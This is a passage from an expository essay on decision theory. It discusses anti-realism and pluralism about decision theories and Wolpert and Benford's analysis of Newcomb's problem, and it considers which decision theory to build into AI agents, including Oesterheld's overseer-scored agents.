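Gerdes thinks there is probably no such fact. In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Gerdes compares decision theories to models of computation. Computer scientists choose between Turing machines, register machines and finite automata depending on the problem, and don't ask which is the *true* model. Gerdes thinks arguments about the best decision theory are more like arguments about the best programming language than arguments about the chemical structure of benzene.

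People may think otherwise because they can imagine what each theory's followers get in Newcomb's problem and feel that one theory is obviously better. Gerdes uses Floating Decision Theory to undermine this confidence, since it also wins if we only imagine the outcomes it recommends. Our ordinary sense of a better choice did not develop for cases where the agent's makeup already settles the choice, so we have to specify what we are comparing, and the eight questions are different ways to do that.

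Gerdes argues that once we have chosen a question, there is nothing left to debate. On this view, if we hold the agent's makeup fixed and treat choices as small miracles, CDT gives the best outcomes by definition. But when a causal decision theorist is about to buy one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes, a miracle that stopped the purchase would save 25 cents on average, so CDT does not give the best outcome in that case. Dorr, Gallow and others also disagree about what stays the same when someone acts differently, so even the question about a single act needs further argument before it has a definite answer. Gerdes could respond that the question was not yet precise enough.

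Gerdes recommends choosing between the questions according to what we want to achieve. This works for a programmer who wants rich agents, but it is less helpful to a person who must take either one box or two and just wants as much money as possible. Causal and evidential decision theorists both have that aim but disagree about which choice serves it.

Gerdes doesn't claim to have proved that there is no best theory. Someone might discover a single standard implicit in the way all competent English speakers use the word "better". But Gerdes thinks this would be a fact about language, and we would learn nothing significant about the world from it.

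A reader objected that people could once have said the same about the study of materials. Before modern chemistry, people had the four classical elements, alchemy, and the practical knowledge of metalworkers and distillers. Each was useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists discovered chemical elements and molecules, which explained far more than any earlier account. Decision theory has already gained probability theory, utility theory and the Nash equilibrium, and this reader expected more discoveries of that kind.

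Another reader answered that the comparison with chemistry suits decision theory only if its purpose is to make useful agents or predictions. People who argue that EDT gives us reason to cooperate with beings elsewhere in a multiverse seem to want to know what is rational, not which abstraction is useful. Chemists could also run experiments that would show an older account to be wrong. Experiments can show how one-boxers and two-boxers fare, but both sides already agree about that. A new idea in decision theory might still dissolve the dispute, but the success of chemistry is weak evidence that one will.

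Another objection is that Gerdes's comparison with models of computation supports the opposite conclusion, because computer scientists can rank these models. A Turing machine can check whether a string of any length consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, while no finite automaton can. Decision theories might have a similar ranking, in which some are better than others for any agent able to use them. But computer scientists rank models by a stated criterion, the set of problems each can solve, and a ranking of decision theories needs a criterion too. If the criterion is winnings in every fair problem, Skalse's boxes show that no theory can be at the top, though some could still rank below others.

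A less sweeping view keeps the notion of rational choice but denies that it is fully precise. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that EDT and CDT are each one way of sharpening it. The word "tall" is imprecise in a similar way. We could draw the line at 180 or 185 centimetres, and someone two metres tall would count as tall either way. On this view, the student with an exam should definitely study, since both theories recommend it, but there may be no definite answer to whether one-boxing is permissible. This explains why the theories agree so often and why Newcomb's problem seems impossible to settle. Defenders of the view still have to explain why EDT and CDT are acceptable sharpenings of rationality and Floating Decision Theory is not.

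### Two games in one problem

Newcomb's problem itself might also be flawed. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that it combines two incompatible games. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

Let *y* be your choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. Probability theory allows two ways of breaking down the probability of each combination:

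P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Wolpert and Benford use the first for a player they call Fearful and the second for a player they call Realist. The two players disagree about which of these probabilities you control.

| Player | What you control | What the predictor controls | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | How probable each choice is | How probable each forecast is, given your choice | One box |
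| Realist | How probable each choice is, whatever the forecast | How probable each forecast is | Both boxes |

Suppose you take both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the forecast, as Realist thinks you can, so your choice and the forecast are independent. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability *q*, the forecast will be right with probability *q* when you take both boxes and 1 − *q* when you take one. These probabilities add up to 100%, so they can't both be 99%, or even 51%. Fearful's predictor is therefore incompatible with Realist's freedom to choose any probabilities. The games are compatible only if you are certain to make one particular choice, or if the predictor does no better than chance.

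Wolpert and Benford conclude that the puzzle doesn't depend on near-perfect prediction. They also deny that it reveals a conflict between maximising expected utility and choosing a dominant act. Fearful and Realist both maximise expected utility, they argue, but in different games. In one variation, you can choose which game to play. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game pays $1,000,000. Realist's pays $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability that the opaque box is full, so you should choose Realist's game only if that probability is above 0.999.

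The proof shows that the two descriptions of your freedom are incompatible, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require both. Wolpert and Benford's models include only the choice and the forecast. If we add the agent's makeup as a cause of both, the forecast can be 99% accurate even though the choice has no effect on it. The problem is then consistent, and EDT and CDT still disagree about it. A causal theorist only needs to compare two acts with the same forecast, which doesn't require Realist's freedom to set any probabilities. Wolpert and Benford's analysis is more convincing as an explanation of the stalemate that Horgan described. Fearful preserves the match between choice and forecast, and Realist preserves the forecast's independence from the choice, but neither model includes the makeup that explains how both can be true.

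### What to build

Decision theories agree more about which agent to build than about which option to choose, because a programmer can usually write an agent's code before a predictor reads it. Gerdes's programmers do equally well whether they use CDT or EDT to decide what code to write. Garfinkel likewise thinks that CDT, EDT and updateless theories all favour building AI systems that one-box, even when the boxes are transparent.

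It can still matter whether one is building an agent or changing oneself. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, a programmer who writes both and wants both to do well should make them cooperate. But Garfinkel points out that, under CDT, a program that can revise only itself should commit to defecting.

Bensinger thinks the strange advice of CDT and EDT reveals gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He says his institute doesn't study decision theory mainly to choose a theory to install in machines. He expects the same principles to apply to people and machines, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. Garfinkel doubts that knowing the correct criterion would teach us much about how decision-making works.

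The decision theory a programmer installs in an agent may not determine what the agent does. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. This is a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act in ways that earn rewards. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much good it has done. The agent uses a decision theory to choose an act, but the overseer's estimates may follow a different one.

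Suppose this agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, the score depends only on the money. An agent that uses CDT takes both boxes and an agent that uses EDT takes one, whichever theory the overseer prefers.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the choice. An overseer who uses EDT's formula scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The choice directly causes the score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer who uses CDT's formula scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

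| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer uses CDT | Overseer uses EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The money | EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | CDT | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | EDT | Both boxes | One box |

Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that it has probably received a million dollars, so EDT's figure is her best estimate of the result. But if she uses that figure as the score, the agent will one-box. To make it two-box, as she thinks it should, she has to give scores that she considers inaccurate. If designers want the agent to follow the overseer's theory, Oesterheld advises having her assign the score before she makes new observations of the world, though less accurate scores may slow the agent's learning. If she bases the score on both the choice and its results, the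 designers need to align the agent's theory with hers.

Oesterheld also notes that someone who has found the right decision theory might not want to install it in an agent, since CDT and EDT each recommend switching to a slightly different theory. Designers could make the switch themselves or install the original theory and let the agent revise it. These options can have different results if a predictor reads the agent's code before the agent revises it.
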